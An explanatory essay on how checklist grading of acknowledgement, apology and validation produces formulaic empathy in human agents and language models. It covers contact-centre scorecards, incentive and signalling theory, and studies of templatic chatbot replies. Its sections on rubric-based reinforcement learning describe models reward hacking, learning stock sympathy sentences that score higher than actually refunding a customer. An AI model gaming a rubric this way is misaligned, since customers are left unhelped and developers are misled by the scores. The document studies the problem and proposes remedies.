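# Formulaic empathy when de-escalation is rewarded by checklist

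## De-escalation checklists and what they reward

De-escalation means lowering another person's anger or distress during an encounter. Nurses, police officers and call-centre agents do it at work, and companies now use chatbots and voice assistants for some of it. Organisations often teach their staff a short list of behaviours, such as acknowledging the other person's feeling and apologising, and then check whether staff performed them. Developers can use the same sort of list to train a language model. The worry is that such lists produce formulaic empathy, meaning sympathetic sentences that are much the same whatever has gone wrong.

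Psychiatric nurses and their colleagues have written a good deal about de-escalation without settling what the word covers. A review of training in forensic psychiatry, *Is mental health staff training in de-escalation techniques effective*, finds that writers still define the terms rather vaguely. *Nursing Perspectives* repeats a guideline's definition of de-escalation as the use of verbal and nonverbal skills aimed at defusing anger and stopping aggression. Because this definition depends on the speaker's aim, a nurse could meet it by using every one of the skills with the right aim, yet leave the patient as furious as before. That would not count as de-escalation if the term were defined by lowered anger.

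De-escalation can be graded by process or by outcome. A process criterion tests what the speaker did, for example whether she apologised. An outcome criterion tests what happened to the other person, for example whether he became calmer or got his problem solved. The incident log in *Differentiating Therapeutic Responses That Reduce Restrictive Practice Use and Situational Aggression* covers both. One section records the nurses' responses, such as active listening, limit-setting, distraction or a change of surroundings. Another records the level of aggression before and after, on a six-point scale where 1 is calm, 2 is agitation such as pacing, and 3 is verbal abuse or threats. A researcher can therefore check whether a given response was associated with a drop in aggression, which an employer who records only the responses cannot do.

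### Where the three behaviours come from

Three prescribed behaviours recur: acknowledgement, apology and validation. A prescribed behaviour is an observable act that a script, trainer or scoring sheet requires of the speaker. Validation means telling someone that their feeling is understandable or justified. The three behaviours do not all have the same source.

Acknowledgement and validation are common in clinical training. In *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence*, Seiyad, Nimako and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies from healthcare and found empathetic listening and validation among the recurring strategies. Several of their ten categories of technique require more than the right wording, such as negotiating flexibly, offering a choice of treatment or moving the patient somewhere quieter. The review favours de-escalation overall,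 but the evidence is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. The training studies mostly reported gains in the staff's own knowledge and confidence, and the outcome measures varied so much that Seiyad and colleagues did not pool the results. The larger reductions in violence tended to come from programmes that combined training with other measures, such as incident reporting and team response protocols, so it is hard to credit any particular sentence with the effect. The patients were also often ill or frightened, and in the same room as the speaker, conditions quite different from those of a billing complaint in a chat window.

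The *Protocol for the management of psychiatric patients with psychomotor agitation* recommends active listening as a way to identify the patient's feelings and needs, so that staff can act on them. Staff who respond warmly but learn nothing about those feelings and needs have missed the purpose of listening.

Apology comes from service recovery, the business practice of winning back customers after something has gone wrong, and is not among the ten clinical categories. *Strategy 6P*, a guide from the United States Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists six steps: apologise or acknowledge; listen, empathise and ask open questions; fix the problem quickly and fairly; offer atonement; follow up; and remember your promises. Only the first two are mainly talk. The guide also says that customers whose problems remain unsolved are the least satisfied, and it warns against offering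 planned solutions in a way that makes staff seem to "behave like robots". The apology is therefore meant to begin a repair. But it is also the easiest part to grade from a recording, which can't show whether a refund arrived the following week.

The Children's Hospital Association's *The Secrets to Stellar Customer Service in Health Care* (2020) reports that hospital staff had difficulty when trainers asked them to apologise on cue. Emergency department staff found it hard to say "I'm sorry" for long waits when the department was full and they did not feel accountable. Staff on other units had the same trouble when families complained about semi-private rooms and no others were available. The suggested remedy was to help staff depersonalise the apology and think of it as powerful words of acknowledgement.

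This is close to ritual performance, which means carrying out a prescribed behaviour because someone expects or scores it, whether or not the situation calls for it. The hospital cases are borderline, because a family that has waited five hours may well be owed an expression of regret, even from someone who did nothing wrong. *Dear Customer Service Centers, Please Stop It With the Scripted Empathy* (Lewis, 2016) gives a clearer example, an opening it presents as typical of a call about a dead cable connection. The agent thanks the caller for five years of custom, says how sincerely sorry he is, mentions his own love of television, and only then confirms that the cable is not working. The cable company Comcast, whose former agents complained to Lewis about scripting, replied that it gives staff suggested guides, not scripts.

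### What is on a scorecard

Contact centres grade calls through a process called quality assurance, which Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) describe in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. Evaluators traditionally review a sample of interactions, typically under 5 per cent, and fill in a standard form for each one. Companies have begun to give this job to large language models, which can read far more transcripts than a supervisor can. The scores influence agents' pay and promotion.

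The form is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader scores separately and then adds up. Many of the items are presence criteria. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on training models against rubrics, classes an item as presence-based if it concerns whether a response contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer, a format or a tone. A response that contains the content meets the item, however poorly the content fits the occasion. In the trade press, Call Centre Helper's *How to Create a Contact Centre Quality Scorecard* includes a sample question on whether the advisor showed empathy by reflecting back the customer's experience. A strict grader could read that as a question about quality, but a hurried one will listen only for a sentence that reflects the experience back.

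Other items penalize certain phrases. Tethr, a vendor, advises managers to give a negative score to "powerless-to-help" language such as "There's nothing I can do", so that agents learn to avoid it. An agent who has no authority to issue a refund will then look for another way to say so, but she still won't be able to issue one.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues print six items that contact centres use, each worded five ways, for a total of thirty questions. One item concerns the disclosure of personal data, and the table summarises the other five.

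| Item | A call passes when | What the grader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Active Listening | the agent acknowledges the concern, confirms understanding and states readiness to assist | process, by presence |
| Matching the customer's tone | the agent stays calm and professional and does not sound robotic, scripted or overly formal | process, by manner |
| Work Avoidance | the agent does not dodge the request or dismiss it | process, by absence |
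| Customer Positive Experience | the customer shows no dissatisfaction or rejection at the end | outcome, by mood |
| Issue Resolution | the agent provides a resolution or full clarification and the customer acknowledges it | outcome, by remedy |

The item on positive experience is surprising because its instructions list empathetic language and de-escalation as supporting behaviours but make them optional. If the customer shows no dissatisfaction at the end, the grader must pass the call, even if the agent displayed no positive behaviour and nobody solved the problem. This makes the item a lenient outcome criterion, since a call passes even when the customer has given up and says goodbye politely.

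The item on tone conflicts with the one on listening. An agent who recites her acknowledgement in the approved words passes the listening item but risks failing the tone item, which lists "scripted" as a ground for failure. Scorecards therefore don't reward only ritual. One scorecard can measure both process and outcome, and one item can penalise the stiffness that another encourages. What agents learn will depend on how heavily each item is weighted and whether graders can tell a scripted sentence from a natural one.

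There is some reason to doubt automated graders. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 language models on 3,000 real transcripts, changing details that should not affect the verdict. To see whether the models over-reward performative empathy, one type of rewrite made the language more emotional, from "I understand" to "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that", but kept the practical result the same. Across all types of rewrite, including changes to the agent's name and past scores, the models reversed between 5.4 and 13.0 per cent of their yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the model. These figures combine all the types of rewrite and count reversals in either direction, so they show that irrelevant details sway automated graders, but not that the graders reward effusive empathy.

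Developers now grade AI systems on similar forms. *Testing the Testers* (2025), a paper on platforms for testing voice assistants, includes yes-or-no items on whether the conversation reached a specified outcome and whether the assistant ended the call appropriately, with a goodbye. For another item, the grader estimates how satisfied it would have been as the customer. This looks like an outcome measure, but no customer supplies the answer. *Empathic Prompting* (2025) describes an AI judge that scores a chatbot's empathy with three checks. A reply that doesn't recognize feelings scores 0 to 2, shallow recognition scores 3 to 5, and a reply that meets all three checks with high quality typically scores 9 or 10. The upper bands try to measure quality, but a reply can get out of the lowest band by mentioning the feeling.

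### Training a model against the list

A human agent can decide that the score is not worth chasing, but for a language model in training, the score directly changes what it will write next time. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word and choosing among them. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a prompt, such as a customer's complaint, and have it write several replies. A second model, the verifier, marks each rubric item yes or no. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the reward for a reply is the weight of the items it satisfies divided by the total weight, giving a number between 0 and 1. Items for things to avoid earn their weight when the reply avoids them. An algorithm such as Group Relative Policy Optimization then compares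 each reply's reward with the average of its group and adjusts the model to make above-average replies more probable and below-average replies less probable. After many rounds the model writes in whatever way scored well, so it can learn to apologise without being instructed to and without any customer taking part.

### The double charge

Suppose a company charges a customer twice for one order, and she sends an angry message. The company grades replies on four equally weighted items: whether the reply names her feeling, apologises, validates the feeling, and offers help.

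Reply A reads: "I can hear how frustrated you are, and I'm so sorry about this. Anyone would be upset to see that on their statement. I'm here to help." It satisfies all four checklist items, but the customer still has not been refunded. Reply B reads: "The second charge was our error. I have refunded it." It satisfies one of the four, because a grader can count the refund as help.

These correspond to rewards of 1.0 and 0.25. If a model in training had written only these two replies, the group's average reward would be 0.625. Because A scores above that average and B below it, the update would make the model more likely to write A.

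Adding a fifth item for the refund changes little if all the items have equal weight, because A still scores 4 out of 5 and B scores 2 out of 5. B would come out ahead only if the refund weighed more than three times as much as each of the other items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem with weighted sums, in which a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. A stronger repair is to make the refund a condition for receiving any reward. The scheme in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion, so A would get nothing and B would keep its 0.4.

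Even then, B is not the highest-scoring reply. A third reply, C, which refunds the money and also includes A's sentences, scores 1.0 under every version of the rubric. Making the refund essential therefore removes the reward for empty sympathy but still rewards adding sympathy to every reply. The scores don't show whether C is better than B for the customer, who may be glad of the apology or may skim past it to find out about her money.

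The case also leaves out agents who have no authority to give refunds. Such an agent may have only A to offer, and the relevant comparison is then with a colder reply that fixes just as little.

Researchers have reason to expect that scores of this kind will lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from what its designers wanted to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues report it in medical and science answers, and *MetaRubric* (2026) documents judges that give high marks to empty assurances. Sympathy might be different, though, because it doesn't depend on getting facts right the way a medical answer does. A stock apology, like "how do you do", could serve its purpose even if it is poor evidence of care.

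Three questions need separate evidence, because a yes to one does not settle the next. Does rewarding acknowledgement, apology and validation make people or models use them formulaically? Do recipients notice? Does the formula calm an angry customer, have no effect, or irritate her further?

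## Theory of why rewarded phrases become formulas and when formulas still work

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 management essay, Kerr (1995) starts from the claim that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or "at least pretend to do" them, often to the virtual exclusion of everything else. Empathy is easier to fake than a physical action, such as a nurse moving a patient to a quieter room. An agent can say "I understand how you feel" without having understood anything, and someone who grades the transcript will have trouble telling the difference.

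### Effort moves to the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) formalized this worry in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In one example, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel her house. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing to her without some of these. The contractor finds effort equally hard whichever task he spends it on, and he doesn't mind working up to some limit even for no extra pay.

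Suppose the homeowner pays the worker a fixed wage. He works up to his limit, has no preference about how to divide his time between speed and care, and is willing to divide it as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, he spends every hour on speed, because it earns him extra money and is no more tiring than care. The best contract in this model therefore contains no bonus, even though timely completion is valuable and she can measure it.

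Applying this to contact centres is a little odd, because Holmstrom and Milgrom treat courtesy as unmeasured. A scorecard counts courteous wording, but the grader may never learn whether the refund arrived. The model's direct prediction, that an agent with a bonus for acknowledgements will stop solving problems, seems too strong. A stock sentence takes a few seconds and hardly competes with issuing a refund, and many scorecards also include an item for resolution. It is more believable that the agent will stop listening closely enough to say something that fits the customer, since that takes attention and the stock sentence makes it unnecessary.

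A more general version of the model allows the two tasks to help each other. The best bonus for the measured task then rises and falls with the quantity

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more of the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one. C₁₂ measures how much working on one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly the unmeasured task becomes tiring on its own. The bonus should shrink, possibly below zero, if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive), and grow if doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

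Much therefore depends on whether acknowledging a complaint makes it easier to fix. It plausibly does when the agent has to find out what went wrong before she can acknowledge it, as in the active listening described in clinical guidance. In that case an employer would be right to reward acknowledgement. But if "I understand your frustration" earns the same credit, the agent can collect the bonus without finding out anything, and acknowledging the complaint no longer helps her fix it.

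Boettger and Greer (1994) also criticise Kerr's argument directly in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to pursue two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. A contact centre arguably has two such goals, since it wants agents never to be rude to customers and also to use their judgement. Rewarding a minimum of courtesy while hoping for judgement might be the best it can do, at least if the courtesy does no harm.

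### A phrase that passes everywhere

Write x for the customer's message, y for the reply and wₖ for the weight of item k, and let zₖ equal 1 if the reply passes that item and 0 if it fails. The checklist reward is then

R(x, y) = [w₁z₁(x, y) + … + wₙzₙ(x, y)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

For a pure presence criterion, zₖ depends only on y, not on the customer's message. A sentence that passes once will therefore pass every time, so a speaker with one such sentence for each item can add them all to any reply and receive the full reward.

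For a human agent, the stock sentence is also the easiest way to get that reward. A tailored sentence takes more thought and is somewhat less likely to pass. "Two charges in the week your rent is due" shows attention to the customer's trouble, but it contains no word for a feeling, so a hurried grader may mark it as a miss. The agent gets no extra reward for the better fit, so one who cares only about her score will use the stock sentence. One who also cares about the customer may still tailor hers, but the formula can't be used to predict how many such agents there are.

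This argument doesn't apply neatly to language models, because writing a specific sentence doesn't tire them more than writing a general one. They probably come to favour general phrases because those phrases fit more complaints. The same model answers complaints about lost parcels, double charges and cancelled flights. Training can reinforce a general apology on all of these, but a sentence about a second charge only on billing complaints. Over many rounds, the general phrase receives far more reinforcement. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a large model can also learn to vary its wording with the topic.

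### The double charge with four sampled replies

Suppose the model writes four replies to the customer with the duplicate charge, and each of the four checklist items is worth one point. The replies average 2.25 points, and each reply's advantage is its score minus that average.

| Reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the feeling, apologises, validates, offers help; no refund | 4 | +1.75 |
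| The same without the validating sentence; no refund | 3 | +0.75 |
| "The second charge was our error. I have refunded it." | 1 | −1.25 |
| "How can I help?" | 1 | −1.25 |

A negative advantage makes a reply less likely, so training discourages the refund as much as a reply that does nothing, even though the developers never penalised refunds. Some versions of the algorithm also divide the advantage by the spread of the scores, which changes its size but not its sign.

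Once the model has learned this and all four replies contain the four sentences, every reply scores 4, the average is 4, and every advantage is zero. Training on this checklist no longer pushes the model towards the phrases, but it doesn't push the model away from them. A reply that added a refund to the sympathy would also score 4, so training wouldn't reinforce the refund.

If a developer notices the problem only at that stage, adding a heavily weighted item for refunds may not help, because the model may no longer write any replies that issue them. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on keeping a model's samples varied, describes this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model whose attempts have become alike gets feedback only on variants of one solution and stops improving. The same could happen with customer complaints, but if the model still issues refunds now and then, the new item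 could reward those replies.

The calculation explains why the content of the four items spreads, but not why the wording should be the same each time. Thousands of different sentences would satisfy all four items and score 4.

### Familiar wording as the tie-breaker

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how such ties break. Trained models tend to give a narrow set of answers when many would do, a problem called mode collapse. In the paper's illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time. The paper attributes much of mode collapse to typicality bias, meaning that the people who rate answers prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, regardless of whether it is better.

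They write the rating of a reply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the reply's true usefulness, and ε is noise. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model, the version before this training, would write the reply. A base model has learned to predict ordinary text, so it gives typical wording a high probability. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for typical wording.

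Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public dataset. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The reply that a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful overall. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each ± 0.07.

This is decent evidence that raters lean towards familiar replies, though correctness is only part of usefulness. Typical replies may be clearer or better organised, so some of α could reflect real quality. The raters were also judging general answers, not apologies to someone who had just lost money.

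The next step shows how a mild preference can turn into a formula. Developers usually train a model to earn a high rating while penalising it for drifting too far from the base model. Write β for the strength of that penalty. The best policy under these two pressures is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally useful replies, the last factor is the same and cancels, leaving the base model's probability raised to the power γ. With no typicality bias, γ is 1 and the model keeps the base model's variety. Any positive bias raises γ above 1, which makes common replies more likely and rare ones less likely.

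Suppose the base model has three equally good ways to acknowledge a billing complaint and uses them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. Take γ to be 4, a number chosen only for illustration. Raising each share to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. The commonest opening was already the favourite, and now it appears in nearly nine replies out of ten. No rater ever had to dislike the other two. (The published estimates of α don't tell us the real γ, partly because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token and not to that of a whole reply.)

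It isn't obvious that this carries over to a checklist, where a verifier answers yes or no and gives no marks for style, but there are two likely routes. Developers often train on human preferences before they train on a rubric, so the model may already overuse certain phrases when rubric training begins. The verifier may also be biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links overreliance on surface features in preference models, which developers train to imitate human ratings, to artefacts in the training data that the usual training process magnifies. A verifier with a similar bias might recognise "I'm so sorry for the frustration this has caused" more readily than an apology in unusual words.

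Researchers also disagree about how much of the sameness comes from raters' taste. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu which found that training on example answers preserved variety, whereas a common method of training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, the answers to between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in one test all meant the same thing for a given question. Typicality bias could explain this, but so could a fault in the optimisation method. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) instead attributes the sameness to a defect in how models sample after training to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe typicality bias as worsening the algorithmic causes.

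Their remedy suggests that models can still produce varied answers. When they asked models for several answers and the probability of each, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked directly. A model that always opens with the same apology could probably write others if a developer changed the prompt.

### What an acknowledgement tells the customer

Signalling theory, the economic study of how people infer hidden facts from what others choose to do, gives one reason to doubt that a formula still works. *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) applies it to apologies. In Ho's theory, the people who might apologise differ in ways that the injured party can't see, and apologies are more common in long relationships, early in relationships, and between well-matched partners. A caller and a contact-centre agent will probably never speak again. If Ho is right, unrewarded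 apologies should be less common between them than between old business partners, and an employer who rewards apologies will get many from agents who would otherwise have stayed silent.

A small calculation shows how this affects the customer's beliefs. Suppose that half of agents will fix her problem, half won't, and she can't tell which kind she has. With no reward in place, 80 of every 100 agents who will fix the problem acknowledge it first, and so do 20 of every 100 who won't. Of every 100 agents who acknowledge the problem, 80 will therefore fix it, so hearing an acknowledgement should raise her estimate of the chance of a fix from 50 to 80 per cent.

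Now the employer rewards acknowledgement, and the rates rise to 98 per cent for fixers and 95 per cent for non-fixers. With 100 of each, 193 agents say the words and 98 of them are fixers, so the chance of a fix after hearing the words is about 51 per cent. She started at 50 per cent, so she has learned almost nothing from them. This can happen without anyone lying, and the agents who meant the words before may mean them just as much now.

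Once the acknowledgement is rewarded, customers learn little from hearing it, but leaving it out still counts against the agent. Before the reward, an agent who left it out had a 20 per cent chance of fixing the problem. After the reward, 2 in every 100 fixers and 5 in every 100 non-fixers leave it out, so with equal numbers of each, an agent who does so has a 2 in 7 chance, or about 29 per cent. An employer who tried dropping the phrase from a few calls might see customers react badly and conclude that the phrase works.

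The result for silence is fragile, however, because it depends on which few agents stay silent. If the best agents skip the script to get on with the refund, so that 95 per cent of fixers and 98 per cent of the others say the words, silence becomes a good sign, implying a 71 per cent chance of a fix.

Signals usually stay honest because sending them requires a sacrifice. A column at VoxEU on the theory ranks apologies by how much the speaker gives up. Flowers work well, especially expensive ones, while "it wasn't my fault" is perhaps the least effective because the speaker gives up the least by saying it. A refund is also a sacrifice in this sense. The four checklist sentences require almost none, and once an employer pays agents to say them, agents gain by doing so.

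Apology laws, which some places have passed to stop courts from treating an apology as evidence of fault, are a close parallel. *Why do apology laws fail* (2021) models their effect. In the model, apologising without such a law is risky because the other side can reject the apology and use it in court. Once the law removes that risk, insincere defendants apologise too, so plaintiffs accept fewer apologies and fewer cases settle. This result depends on plaintiffs caring about the relationship and valuing a sincere apology. Many customers with a billing problem only want their money back, so they would lose less when empathetic phrases stop being a sign of sincerity.

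People don't always behave as the theory predicts. *Explaining Cheap Signals and Trust Re-Extension* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014) starts from the observation that anonymous strangers who have broken someone's trust often regain it through promises and apologies that cost them nothing. Customers may also want to know whether the speaker cares, as well as whether a refund is coming. The Behavioural Insights Team describes research by Alison Wood Brooks on "superfluous" apologies, such as saying sorry for a train delay one had no part in. These raised trust in the speaker, seemingly because listeners took them as a sign of empathy. Such an apology can be evidence that the speaker cares even when it gives no information about repairs. If the listener knows the speaker is rewarded for apologising, that evidence should become weaker too.

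### The case for the formula

Signalling theory treats an apology as evidence about the speaker. The sociologist Erving Goffman's different account, in *Relations in Public* (1971), is the best reason to expect stock apologies to work. He described remedial interchanges, in which someone who may have given offence apologises or explains and the other person responds. According to EBSCO's summary, their function is to change the meaning of an apparently offensive act. A review of the book in *Remembering Erving Goffman* adds that they let people re-establish relations. It also lists greetings and inquiries about someone's health among the rituals Goffman found throughout public life.

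A man steps on a stranger's foot on a bus and says "sorry". She says "that's all right" without judging how likely he is to feel remorse, and she would find it strange if he tried to prove it. Before he spoke, she could have taken the act as contempt or carelessness. "Sorry" rules that out by showing that he knows he broke a rule and accepts the rule. It works quickly because everyone uses the same word. An original apology would be less effective because she would first have to figure out that it was an apology.

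On this view, the 51 per cent in the signalling calculation is irrelevant, because the customer wanted the company to treat the double charge as a wrong done to her and wasn't using the apology to predict a refund. The agent does that by saying the conventional words, whether or not he feels anything and even if she knows that his employer requires them. People don't resent a greeting for being conventional, but they may well resent not getting one. If the agent goes straight to the account number, however efficiently, the customer may conclude that the company sees nothing to be sorry for.

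Recorded conversations provide some support for this. Heritage, Raymond and Drew (2019), in *Constructing apologies*, studied over 200 apologies in British and American telephone calls. In one call a woman complains that she hasn't heard from her optician. He replies that he tried to reach her and got no answer. She says "Oh dear", which treats the matter as bad luck, and he then absolves her as if she had apologised. He evidently thought an apology was due and noticed that it hadn't come. He didn't get angry, though, so the case is better evidence that people notice a missing apology than that it angers them.

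Goffman also held that an apology should be proportional to the offence, which limits where formulas work and brings his theory close to the views of those who criticise scripts. Heritage and colleagues rank apologies on a scale from a bare "sorry", through "I'm sorry" and "I'm terribly sorry", to versions that name the offence and account for it. People adjust their apologies as they speak. One man, apologising for being a bit vague, begins to say "I'm sorry" but stops and says just "sorry", apparently because the longer form was too much for so small a lapse.

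A double charge is more serious than vagueness, and convention seems to call for something like "I'm sorry we charged you twice; our system sent the payment again by mistake". Saying the same "I'm so sorry about this" for a double charge, a typing error and a missed flight is therefore a poor ritual by Goffman's standard, but it earns full marks each time if the criterion is only that an apology is present.

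But proportionality is looser in practice. In earlier statistical work, Heritage and Raymond found that minor offences tended to get minimal apologies, but their evidence for a link between offence and apology was inconclusive for larger offences. Part of the reason is that speakers spread an apology over several turns. In one call, a woman explains at length why she can't work extra hours and then says only "I'm sorry", which the other woman accepts because the explanation had already made the offence clear. An angry customer has usually just described the offence in detail, so a short stock apology straight after her complaint may fit well enough. Heritage and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people still treat proportionality as the norm, even when they depart from it.

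Their callers were mostly settling everyday matters that involved little money. Remedial exchanges restore relations between people, but a customer who was charged twice is still owed a refund after a good apology.

### First exposure, repetition and omission

These theories conflict less than they appear to. The incentive argument and typicality bias concern what speakers write and what raters reward, while signalling and ritual concern how the words affect the hearer. If Goffman is right about hearers, an agent's phrases could become entirely formulaic and still calm people. The table shows what each theory predicts when someone first encounters the phrase, when she has encountered it often, and when a speaker leaves it out. Some of these predictions are inferences, because the theories weren't about scorecards.

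| Theory | First exposure | Repetition | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The phrase appears whether or not it fits | It recurs in every graded encounter | Rare for as long as the phrase earns points |
| Typicality bias | Raters like the phrase because it is familiar | Wording converges, and raters who see only a few replies don't notice | A reply in unusual words gets lower ratings |
| Signalling | The phrase raises trust if the customer doesn't know about the reward | Trust falls as she hears it from agents who fix nothing | Trust falls, unless good agents are the ones who skip it |
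| Ritual | The phrase calms her if it suits the size of the offence | It lasts across encounters, as a greeting does | It offends |

In the signalling account, the acknowledgement works on first exposure because the customer still assumes the old rates of 80 and 20 per cent. When she hears it, she thinks a fix is 80 per cent likely, but the true figure is 51. She will correct her estimate after several fruitless calls. The prediction therefore applies to experienced customers, and an experiment that gives each person one conversation could miss the effect completely.

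Typicality bias complicates this account. One psychological finding behind it is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more as they encounter them more often. If that holds for apologies, a phrase could become more pleasant with repetition even as it becomes less informative. But the research was about liking in general, and an angry customer on her third call about the same charge may not respond the same way. Repeated apologies are also a problem in ritual theory, where the exchange is complete once she has accepted an apology. Apologizing again for a charge that is still on her statement may only remind her that the company has broken the rule a second time.

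Experiments that remove the apology won't separate signalling from ritual very well, because both mostly predict that the customer will mind. A more informative experiment would keep the apology and tell her that the agent's employer requires it. The apology should then lose nearly all its effect if she was treating it as evidence, but keep most of it if she was treating it as a courtesy that the company owed her. Field data on repeated apologies would also help separate the two, since signalling predicts that they lose their effect and ritual predicts that they keep it from one grievance to the next.

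## Text analysis of released chatbots and user complaints about their tone

If training makes empathy formulaic, the effect should be visible in released chatbots. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 3,265 replies from six language models with 1,290 human replies, all to Reddit posts by people looking for support. Most of the models' replies made the same kinds of remark in much the same order, but far fewer of the human replies did.

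### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted phrases by empathy tactic, the function a phrase serves in a supportive reply. Three raters started with categories from earlier research, added and merged some as they read, and ended with ten.

| Tactic | Letter | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | gives the writer's own reaction | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
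| Validation | V | treats the feeling as normal or justified | "You're not overreacting" |
| Paraphrasing | P | restates the person's situation or feelings | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Empowerment | E | praises or encourages the person | "You've got this" |
| Reappraisal | R | offers another way to see the situation | "It wasn't your fault" |
| Advice | A | suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
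| Information | I | gives a fact or a resource | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Self-disclosure | – | shares the writer's own experience | "That happened to me too" |
| Assistance | – | offers the writer's own help | "Can I do anything to help?" |
| Questioning | – | asks for more | "How are you feeling?" |

The behaviours on a contact-centre checklist roughly fit this scheme. Acknowledging a feeling counts as paraphrasing if the reply describes the feeling and as validation if the reply calls it normal. "I'm so sorry" counts as an emotional expression, but here it conveys sympathy, not apology, because the people posting on Reddit had no grievance against whoever answered them. The study has no equivalent of a company apologising for a double charge.

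### Who wrote the replies and who tagged them

The first of the paper's two studies used 101 posts about romance, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. They were instructed to write as a close friend of the poster and give the best empathic response they could. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered every post once. They were prompted to act as peer supporters and write an "appropriate and empathic" reply of 100 to 150 words.

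The raters tagged phrases, not whole sentences, and counted a run of the same tactic as one. All three tagged the same 100 replies and agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One rater then tagged the rest. The three raters agreed less about order. Turning one rater's sequence of tactics into another's took 3.68 changes on average, for sequences averaging 10.6 tactics. That is a lot of noise for a study of order, although it wouldn't by itself explain a large gap between models and people.

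For the second study, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 1,000 posts from seven Reddit forums and used each post's top-voted comment of at least 100 words as the human reply. Newer models from the same three families (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) wrote 2,962 replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tagged the replies. Its tags matched the human tags from the first study only moderately, with an average F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. It scored lower on validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45).

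### The template on one reply

Once every phrase has a letter, a reply becomes a string such as XPVPA. Gueorguieva and colleagues described the common order with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The caret marks the start of the reply. Square brackets match any one of the letters inside them. A question mark makes the preceding item optional, and a plus sign allows it to repeat. So `[PV]+` matches P, V, PV, VPVP and so on.

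The paper's worked example is GPT-4 Turbo's answer to someone whose rage at a video game has led to self-harm.

| Part of the template | What it allows | What GPT-4 Turbo wrote |
|---|---|---|
| `^X?` | an optional emotional expression at the start | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | paraphrasing and validation in any order | restates the rage, calls it understandable to feel passionate, mentions the enjoyment |
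| `[XE]?` | an optional emotional expression or empowerment | "it's concerning that" |
| `[AIP]+` | advice, information or paraphrasing | restates that the game is leading to extreme reactions |
| `[VXER]+` | validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal | calls recognising the problem an important first step |
| `[AIP]+` | as before | recommends time limits, breathing exercises and physical activity, with reasons |
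| `[VXER]+` | as before | "Everyone has moments of bad luck" |
| `[AIP]+` | as before | recommends talking to someone trusted or seeing a therapist |

GPT-4 Turbo's reply continues past the end of the template, adding that well-being matters more than any game and that the person is not alone. The template therefore covers 80.8 per cent of the tactics in the reply.

Shorter replies also match the template if they end where one of its earlier stages ends. A friend who writes "You've had an awful week. Go to bed early" has produced PA, which is a complete match. Because the template is so loose, a high match rate means little unless we know how often human replies match it too.

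| Writer | Replies that match (%) | Share of a matching reply covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| Psychology graduates | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| *Second study* | | |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

The second study is the fairer test because Gueorguieva and colleagues built the template from the first study's replies. The models' match rates fell from 83–90 per cent in the first study to 60–83 per cent in the second, but remained far above the rate for people.

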